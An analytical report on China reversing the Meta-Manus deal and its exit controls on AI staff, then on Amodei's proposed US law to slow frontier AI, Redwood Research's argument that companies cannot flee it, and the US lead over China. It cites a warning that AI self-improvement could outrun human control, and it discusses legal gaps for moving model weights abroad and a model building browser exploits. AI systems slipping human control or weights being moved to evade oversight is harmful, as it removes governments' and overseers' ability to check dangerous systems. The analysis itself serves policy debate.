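The order came from the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, under measures in force since 2021. The measures cover both direct and indirect investment (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). Investors must report a deal in advance if it would give them control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. The review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. If a prohibited deal has already gone through, Article 12 requires the parties to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal (程, 2026, *Manus宣布恢复独立运营*).

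On its face, an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one is not foreign investment in China. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, argues that regulators look at the substance of a business instead of the location of its parent company. They could treat Manus as Chinese because its founders were Chinese and it had developed its technology, gathered data and built its business in China. Zhou is inferring this, because the commission published no reasoning. If Zhou is right, the test is much more flexible than the ownership test for American inversions, because it has no fixed threshold at which a Chinese founder's company stops being Chinese.

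A broad legal claim would have achieved little without a way to enforce it. Singapore said that the affair had not broken Singaporean law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). China had no power to enforce its order in Singapore, but it could put pressure on nearly everyone involved.

The Chinese authorities would have had much less power over the founders if they had stayed in Singapore instead of going to Beijing.

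Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG could hardly ignore the order, because they do most of their business in China. Meta also earns money from China. Although China blocks Facebook and Instagram, Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers elsewhere. Customers in China provided about $18 billion of Meta's revenue in 2024, roughly 11 per cent of the total and nine times what Meta paid for Manus. No report shows that this influenced Meta's decision, but defying the order would have put that revenue at risk.

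The authorities could also argue that, because the technology was developed in China, the company needed permission to move it to Singapore if any of it fell under China's export restrictions. But Manus may have had little worth protecting. Ji has acknowledged that it relied on other companies' models and on open-source software, and 宋 thinks its technical framework would be fairly easy to copy. Gordon suggests that Manus may not have been especially strategic, and that the Chinese government acted because the company was so plainly "Singapore-washing", or moving to Singapore to appear less Chinese.

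### What the order achieved

The order kept Manus out of American ownership, which was probably its main purpose, but it did not move the company back to China. Chinese regulators told Manus they would leave its operations alone once it had separated from Meta, and Xiao told staff he planned to return to Singapore, according to the Financial Times as reported in 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. The authorities therefore seem to have objected more to the sale than to the Singapore base. In late September the company was also preparing a version of its product for China, according to Bianews' *Manus创始人肖弘：Manus早于Codex和Claude cowork出现* (2026).

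Meta had about four months with the Manus team before the order to undo the sale, and 宋 reports that the company asked the team to work on Meta's own agent project. Meta's engineers keep whatever they learned from the team, so the order was better suited to preventing future collaboration than to recovering knowledge already shared.

Manus emerged in good condition. None of its roughly 150 employees resigned during the uncertainty, according to 高 and 宋, and its daily revenue rose from $300,000 to nearly $1.5 million in three months. But OpenAI, Google and others built agents into their own products during Manus's eight months of uncertainty, and 宋 concludes that Manus missed its best chance to lead the market.

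Meta appears to have recovered roughly what it paid, but it lost the increase in value. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and existing investors, at a reported valuation of $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). If the $4 billion includes the new money, the business was worth about $3.5 billion, or 75 per cent more than the investors had paid Meta two months earlier. The order in effect gave that gain to the new owners, of whom Tencent is the largest.

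### Wider controls on travel and investment

China had controlled some people's foreign travel for years, particularly officials, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. In 2026 it extended the controls to private AI companies. Some of the new controls are published rules, while others are known only from news reports based on unnamed sources.

| Control | Date | Whom it affects | What triggers it | Evidence |
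|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for AI staff | Reported in May 2026 | Leading AI specialists at private companies | Their job | Unnamed sources |
| Travel approval for relatives | Reported in September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | A relative's job | Unnamed sources |
| Overseas investment rules (Decree 837) | In force since 1 July 2026 | Chinese investors abroad | Transferring banned technology, including through staff | Published text |
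| Exit rules (Decree 841) | In force since 15 September 2026 | Chinese citizens | Breaking export or technology rules in a way that may harm security | Published text |

Top AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must get official permission before any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, adds that the government plans to add more people to the list. Requiring approval for relatives makes it harder for researchers to leave for good, because those whose families cannot travel with them have a reason to return.

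The overseas investment rules would make it harder for another company to follow Manus's route. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), they forbid investors to transfer export-banned technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging overseas training. Transfers of technology that is restricted rather than banned require authorisation. The government can also review overseas investments that may affect national security and order investors to sell their shares. With these powers, it could reverse a sale abroad without first treating it as foreign investment in China.

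The newspaper describes the rules as a ban on moving staff in sensitive sectors abroad without approval. The wording it quotes is narrower and concerns technology that China has banned from export. Under that wording, an engineer who had not worked on such technology could still take a job in Singapore. But a company might struggle to prove that its engineers knew nothing the authorities regarded as banned, particularly since the rules do not specify which transfers threaten national security.

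### What Decree 841 allows

Article 4 of State Council Decree 841, China's regulation on entry and exit, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The translation is from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

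An exit ban under Decree 841 requires both a violation and a possible danger. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and note that the decree creates no general system of exit approval. Bloomberg's sources, however, say people need permission because of their work, whether or not they have broken any rule. Decree 841 therefore provides no obvious legal basis for the reported travel approvals.

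The older Exit and Entry Administration Law comes closer. Since 2013 it has let central departments stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests, even if the citizen has broken no law. The ban on the Manus founders came six months before the decree took effect, so it must have relied on earlier powers.

Decree 841 still adds to the government's powers. It gives the ministry that administers export controls an explicit power over people who break them. Article 4 limits the ban to between six months and three years for other offences, but sets no time limit for technology offences. In *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, Hamamoto (2026) stresses the word "may", which allows a ban before any harm has occurred.

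Article 6 gives people some protection by requiring the authority to tell them in writing why they may not leave and how they can challenge the decision. But the authority can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases almost always involve national security, so the authority could easily withhold the notice in most of them.

No use of the technology provision appears to have been made public. Hamamoto, whose company sells export control software, found no reported case and no detailed implementing rules as of 6 November. The authorities may still have used it, since they have no duty to publish their decisions and someone under a ban has good reason to avoid publicity while hoping to have it lifted.

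China's exit bans can also affect people who work for foreign companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, two decrees issued in April let the government stop such employees from leaving if their company helps enforce foreign sanctions against China. An American AI company with staff in China could therefore put those employees at risk by obeying American export controls.

### Will founders and researchers leave earlier?

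Strict exit controls can keep people from leaving for a long time, as the Soviet Union's did. China's controls are much narrower, and most of its researchers can still leave. People who expect to become important enough to be restricted therefore have a reason to leave before then.

Gordon predicts that Chinese founders may set up companies in Singapore or the United States from the start. They would avoid the hardest part of Manus's move, taking a company with Chinese staff, investors and technology out of China. 宋 compares Manus with Genspark, another agent company with a Chinese founding team, which has had its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, since it began. China would find it harder to claim such a company, although its founders could still face exit bans if they visited China.

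An investor in Singapore, identified only as Ellen, told 霞光AI实验室's *重启人生的Manus，能重启AI出海的游戏规则吗？* (2026) that leading dollar funds in Singapore and Australia were hiring Chinese-speaking managers to find Chinese AI founders who wanted to work abroad. Ellen also saw no sign that Chinese funds investing in dollars had pulled back after the Manus case. This is one investor's account, and Ellen's business helps AI companies expand abroad. It is evidence that investors are still interested, but it doesn't show how many founders have left.

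Bloomberg's September report suggests that researchers face a similar choice. A doctoral student in Beijing can usually leave freely, while a senior engineer at DeepSeek may need permission, so a student who wants an international career has reason to leave before joining a leading company. China would then lose people early in their careers in order to keep those who already know its companies' secrets. A government worried about leaks may accept that trade-off, at least in the short run.

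The controls may also discourage Chinese researchers overseas from returning to China, as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, did. Those who return and succeed may need permission to attend a conference or visit friends in California, and their children may need it too.

Whether controls leave China with more researchers depends on whether they keep more people in the country than they deter from returning. Suppose China has 20,000 AI researchers at home, of whom 1 per cent leave each year, and another 10,000 abroad, of whom 1.7 per cent return each year, about the rate among the leading researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study. That makes 200 departures and 170 returns a year. Controls that halved departures would keep 100 people a year. If they also deterred more than about 60 per cent of those who would have returned, China would end up with fewer researchers than it would without the controls.

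These numbers are only an illustration, and China would lose that many returnees only if people reacted strongly to the controls. But the balance also depends on who the people are. A returning founder might matter more than several engineers who stay because officials refuse to let them travel.

All these effects on founders and researchers are predictions. Observers have recorded only the reversal of one deal, the exit bans on two founders and the condition of one company afterwards. The travel approvals became public only in May, and the decree is less than three months old. The migration data that Stanford HAI uses lag behind recent changes and leave out people in China, so they would miss a student who decided not to leave or a specialist the authorities stopped. The earliest sign that the prediction about founders was right would be a rise in the number of Chinese-founded AI companies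 registered in Singapore, although some of those founders would have gone anyway for access to chips and American investors.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Hamamoto compares China's decree with American and Japanese rules and concludes that, of the three, only China's controls the departure of people who hold sensitive technology. Taiwan has a similar control, but only for travel to mainland China. Under a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with the mainland, people who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level need approval before travelling there, both during that work and for three years after they stop. Anyone who goes without approval faces a fine of between 2 million and 10 million Taiwan dollars, roughly $60,000 to $300,000.

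South Korea relies more on contracts and criminal law. A 2022 law on strategic industries lets a company ask the government to designate its key specialists in fields such as chips and batteries. The company can then sign contracts with them that restrict moves to foreign competitors, and can ask the government for records of their travel in and out of the country. People who leak the country's most important technologies abroad face at least three years in prison.

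Both systems are narrower than the practice reported in China. A Taiwanese chip engineer who needs approval to visit Shanghai can fly to San Francisco without it, and a South Korean specialist who signs such a contract can still travel anywhere. Neither country requires a specialist's spouse or children to ask permission to travel because of the specialist's job. These rules are meant to keep knowledge from a particular rival or competitor, so they are closer to export controls than to a general limit on leaving.

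### The right to leave

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights made this a treaty obligation. Article 12 allows only exceptions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind China as it binds South Korea, the United States and most other countries.

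The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in its 1999 guidance on freedom of movement that a government could not justify stopping someone from leaving merely because that person held state secrets. By that standard, a ban under Decree 841 would be easier to defend than the reported travel approvals, since it depends on a violation and normally comes with written reasons, but its lack of a time limit would still be a problem. Requiring approval because of a person's job resembles the committee's example, and requiring it of the person's children is even harder to justify.

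The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2006, when it ruled against Russia for refusing a passport to a man who had worked for a state rocket developer. The court noted that he could pass on what he knew without going abroad. So can an AI researcher, but one who joins a foreign laboratory can work on its problems every day for years, which helps a rival far more than a few conversations. An exit ban can prevent that, so it does have a security benefit.

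Democracies would therefore have difficulty copying China's approach to keeping AI researchers. The United States Supreme Court has recognised a constitutional freedom to travel abroad since 1958, although it has allowed the government to revoke a passport on national security grounds. An American restriction on departures would probably have to be limited to particular people and secrets. That might help protect a frontier AI company's unpublished methods, but it could not stop a whole research community from moving to a country with looser rules.

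## A slowdown law in the United States

The American government could do little to stop AI researchers from emigrating, but it has far more power over the companies that employ them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, outlines a law Congress could pass to slow those companies down. The law would achieve little if the companies moved abroad to escape it, or if Chinese rivals caught up in the meantime.

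### What the law would require

The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
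- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Regulators could stop the training or use of models that reached set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait, the newest idea, would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. AI companies increasingly use their models for the research that produces better models, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei's earlier essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warned that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

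Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. It has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

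The proposal will be hard to enact. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders also called for limits that day, but Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that their plan gave the government no role. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to pass the law they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

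### Redwood's argument that companies can't leave

Companies have threatened to leave over much milder rules. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argues that for American frontier companies the threat is empty. Its argument has five premises:

1. To escape the American government's control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. If it kept renting American data centres, the government could enforce its rules there.
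2. The president can block most of this without asking Congress, using export controls for the chips and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for money and intellectual property.
3. A company could not move secretly, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff and transport millions of chips.
4. A company that left its assets behind would lose its lead.
5. Officials, Congress and the public would want the president to stop it.

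Redwood accepts that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. It also thinks preventing departure would be easier than nationalisation, because a president generally needs Congress to seize private property.

### Chips already installed and chips still to come

The first two premises are strongest for the chips that companies use today. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of the data centres and have almost all their AI sites in the United States. A company that left the country would often leave behind equipment that belonged to its data-centre provider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022.

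But today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at that rate, it will be about six times as large in two years, and today's chips will make up only 16 per cent of it. A company that put half of its new capacity abroad would then have about 42 per cent of its computing power outside the United States without moving any existing chips.

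An AI company would not need to hide that it was moving computing power abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi in 2025, with the Trump administration's support. Redwood expects that even a gradual shift would meet substantial resistance, and cites the Biden administration's attempt to make companies keep half of their computing power in the United States. The Trump administration has since repealed that rule, so it is weaker evidence of what the government would do now.

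The government would still have some control over the foreign sites, because they need new chips every few years and the chipmakers depend on American equipment. A company that moved its parent abroad would also lose the exemption that November's remote-access rule gives American-owned buyers. A company could move to foreign data centres, but it could not stay at the frontier for long without American permission to expand them.

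### Money, model weights and emergency powers

Under IEEPA, a 1977 law, a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president could then block a company's sale to a foreign parent or its payments to a foreign landlord for a new laboratory. The company would also lose access to American banks and to any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

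The company could argue that the act doesn't apply because it would be fleeing an American rule, so the supposed threat would come from inside the country. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on what counts as an emergency, and Redwood expects them to accept that powerful AI outside American control is a foreign threat. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. Redwood considers that ruling a poor guide because tariffs are taxes, whereas Congress designed the act to allow blocking transactions.

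Model weights are a more serious gap, which Redwood doesn't discuss. Congress amended the act in 1988 and 1994 so that presidents cannot use it to stop exports of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that a file of numbers describing a trained model is information too, and no court appears to have decided whether it is.

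The exemption does not protect material that the government already controls for export on national security grounds. The Commerce Department could close the gap by first restricting the weights under export law, as the Biden administration did for the most capable closed models. But the November rule repealed that general control, so the department would have to impose a new one before the weights left the country. They could leave on a portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte.

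The department can act quickly. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company would also find an export order hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted most such decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. The company could still argue that the order violated the Constitution.

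The third premise, that a company cannot leave secretly, is therefore sound for chips but weak for weights. Smuggling doesn't much change the conclusion about chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 to 100,000 chips, spread among many buyers. A frontier company needs far more than that, and customs officers would be watching for it by name. On weights, Redwood argues that a powerful model appearing abroad without a long training run would expose the company, and that its leaders could then go to prison. That should deter executives, but not a foreign intelligence service.

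### Staff who start again elsewhere

IEEPA also exempts ordinary travel, and California, where most frontier companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Researchers could resign, fly to London and found a new company. Trade secret law would forbid them to take files or use confidential methods, but they would still know which approaches had worked.

Redwood doubts that researchers could compete with their former companies using only what they remember. Anthropic's history suggests that they can, given money and chips. A group that left OpenAI founded the company in 2021, and three years later its models rivalled OpenAI's best. But its founders had American investors and rented American computing power. The French company Mistral has done less well with less money and computing power. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and it became one of Europe's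 leading AI companies, but a recent ranking of the ten strongest models consists almost entirely of systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

So the fourth premise holds for a team that left without chips. Whether leaving would be worthwhile also depends on how long the law would delay a company that stayed. Even xAI, which could buy chips freely, took four months to equip its data centre in Memphis, and a team without a supplier would take much longer. A law that delayed research by two months would not justify leaving, but one that stopped stronger models for several years might. Amodei's law starts with a short wait that an agency can lengthen, so the incentive to leave would grow as the rules tightened, and companies would have time to prepare.

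### A president who dislikes the law

The fifth premise depends on who is president. Export law and IEEPA give the president powers but don't require their use. Redwood expects almost any administration to use them, because both parties regard American leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Its analysis covers companies that might leave for many reasons, including a president's abuse of power. A departure prompted by a slowdown law is a special case, because the president could dislike the law more than the departure.

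Trump cancelled one order on testing AI models and rejected September's call for a slowdown. If Congress overrode a veto, the administration might not enforce the law, in which case the companies would have no reason to leave. Officials might instead enforce it at home but license foreign data centres where the restricted research could continue. Congress could prevent that by applying the wait to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they do the research, and by writing the control on model weights into the law.

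The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how the government treats a frontier company that defies it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

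Redwood reads the dispute as a sign that the reaction to a company's departure would be much harsher. That seems right, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic by excluding it from government work, which pushes a company away. Other officials wanted Anthropic's help. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. A government that relies on a company for such work would have a strong reason to stop it from moving abroad, even while punishing it at home. The conflicting rulings also suggest that a company blocked from leaving could win in court, but only after months of legal uncertainty.

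In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials were courting Anthropic after its clash with the Pentagon, with ideas that included a larger London office and a second stock market listing. These would help the company grow in Britain, but it would still depend on American chips and customers. Anthropic stayed in the United States, fought the designations in court and sold shares to the public. As a listed company, it would have to tell its shareholders about a planned move, so a secret move is even less plausible.

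Redwood's conclusion therefore holds for a whole company that tries to leave abruptly. It is less certain over several years, because computing power and staff can move gradually. It also depends on the government wanting to stop such departures.

### How much a wait slows research

Even if every American company stayed, foreign rivals could do more of what the law delayed. How much ground they gained would depend on how far it set the Americans back, which is not the same as the length of the wait. A company could continue its research with older models in the meantime. Suppose that a new model makes the company's research *s* times as fast. Then

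delay = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

A 90-day wait sets research back 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and 60 days if it makes research three times as fast. The rule would delay research little while AI only assisted researchers and more as AI replaced them, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down. The delay would recur with each much stronger model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the total delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume the rule applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the two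 milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

Lifland finds that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Amodei called the postponement very substantial, but he was referring to the race between companies to release the strongest model.

### Measuring the American lead

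Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best models that companies sell without releasing the weights. For each downloadable model, Raschka found the date when one of these closed models first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

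Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where private models had stood six to seven months before. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best private models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months, which implies a lag of

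5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh.

The table subtracts Lifland's two delays from each estimate, in months, assuming that the rivals keep their present pace.

| Measure | Lead now | After a 2-month delay | After a delay of 3.5 to 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 3 | 1 | None |
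| Mozilla, task length | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Amodei's judgement | 6 to 12 | 4 to 10 | 1 to 8.5 |

By Raschka's figure, China would catch up before AI could do most office work. By the other measures, the United States would probably keep a lead, though perhaps a small one. Each of these measures leaves something out.

Raschka's figure depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leader when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that. Three earlier downloadable models that Raschka lists were further behind on release, by 71 to 130 days.

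The result also depends on the test. In October the firm Artificial Analysis revised its main index to include more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. According to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an article by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old version but twelfth on the new one, with a score of 47 against the leader's 65. 祁 thinks the new index may reveal a gap that older tests had missed. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed to compare models over time.

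The largest omission from the public measure is unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company uses its best model only internally for three months before selling it, the true gap could be three months wider than the public one, unless Chinese companies hold models back for as long. A slowdown law would make the public measure even less reliable. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Such pauses would make China appear to catch up even if the American lead inside the laboratories stayed the same.

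A lead is also a poor measure of danger. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A model six months behind may already be good enough for this kind of crime. An American wait would help against it only by giving companies more time to strengthen their defences.

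### Why China's compute gap is larger than its model gap

China is much further behind in compute. Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. If the biggest sites doubled in capacity every nine months, as worldwide additions of computing capacity do, Huawei's site would be almost three years behind Colossus 2.

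The comparison covers only two sites. China as a whole has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI capacity since 2022, roughly a seventh of the American share, and its companies also rent large amounts abroad. Still, China's domestic chip industry is not on course to catch up soon. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

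Chinese models are only months behind partly because their developers learn from American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). It argues that a government planning a slowdown should ask how the gap would change if America slowed.

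An American delay of two months would shrink the gap with China by two months if China copied nothing from American models, and by one month if half of its progress came from copying. If all of its progress came from copying, China would be delayed equally and the gap would not change. Nobody has measured this share, but tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation the most important channel to close, because it is plausibly large and fixable. The American government could therefore make a slowdown safer by tightening security and limiting distillation at the same time.

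The rule in Amodei's outline would make a company wait before using a new model to improve future models, but would not restrict its sale. If the company could sell the model during the wait, a Chinese developer could distil it, or use it for research through an intermediary, while its maker still could not use it to build better ones. The law would need to delay the model's general release as well, or require much stronger checks on who was using it.

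Theft could also end the lead in a day. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that in July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a nation's hackers could do far more. If China stole a model that could automate AI research, it could use the model immediately. This is a reason to improve security whether or not Congress passes a law. A delay may also give labs time to do so, since Anthropic says it is using its six-week delay partly to protect the next model's weights.

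### Waiting for others or moving first

Governments often respond to these risks by calling for countries to act together. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In the United States, the argument is more about national advantage. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended a 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws partly on national security grounds. Trump and David Sacks make the same case against federal rules.

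The argument is stronger for Britain than for the United States. A British law could slow only a little of the world's frontier research, because most of the chips and nearly all the leading companies are elsewhere. An American law would apply where most of the work takes place, and the closest foreign competitors depend partly on American chips and models.

Some advocates of a slowdown think Amodei asks for too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that developers should stop altogether. He optimistically assumes that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would add at most 84 days.

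Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland doubts that companies could learn to control superhuman AI within a year or two, so a lead of a few months would not give them enough time.

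Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But his figures support part of Lifland's case. In September he wrote that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, while he puts the lead over China at no more than about a year. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, China would catch up. His plan includes coordination with China as its third step, so he and Lifland disagree mostly about the order of the steps.

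If the United States slowed down first, it would lose less than the gap between American and Chinese models suggests, because it would keep its advantage in compute. Under Amodei's wait, companies could keep installing chips and would have more computing power when it ended. A short wait would therefore risk little and would give officials practice in enforcing one. A pause long enough to use up the lead would be riskier, because there is little evidence of how China would respond. The two governments have set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is helpful but far from an agreement to slow down.

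### What an international agreement would change

On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The outline includes no wait or limit on the pace of research, so it alone would not stop rivals from catching up during an American slowdown. But common rules on disclosure and inspection would make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement on pace.

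An agreement that did include a wait would make leaving less attractive. The G20 includes Britain, Canada, France, Japan, India and Saudi Arabia, so it covers many of the places where a company might go. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are not members, but large data centres there depend on chips that the United States can withhold. Researchers who resigned would also have fewer countries where they could continue the same work.

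If the United States and China both accepted rules that delayed them by two months, both would gain that time and the American lead would stay the same. China has the means to enforce its side, as it showed when it forced the sale of Manus to be undone. But it is less certain to agree, because a deal that kept everyone in their present position would leave it second, and Amodei wants to maintain export controls on chips throughout. China might ask the United States to relax those controls in return, which would reduce the compute advantage that makes it safer for America to wait.

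Verification would be even harder. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but they couldn't tell whether a company was using a new model inside it for forbidden research. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants at American companies could check those companies' internal records. China would have to give foreign inspectors similar access to its companies, or the two governments would have to trust each other far more than they do now.

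For this reason the kind of limit matters more in a treaty than in a national law. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that become too capable without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. A compute cap would probably be easier to verify, because inspectors could count chips and measure electricity more easily than they could agree on how dangerous an unreleased model was. Companies could still lie about what the chips were doing.

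Congress could act before there is a treaty. A law could start with a 60-day wait for American companies and require a longer one once China and the other main AI countries had adopted a comparable rule and accepted inspections. Amodei's outline already lets an agency lengthen the wait.
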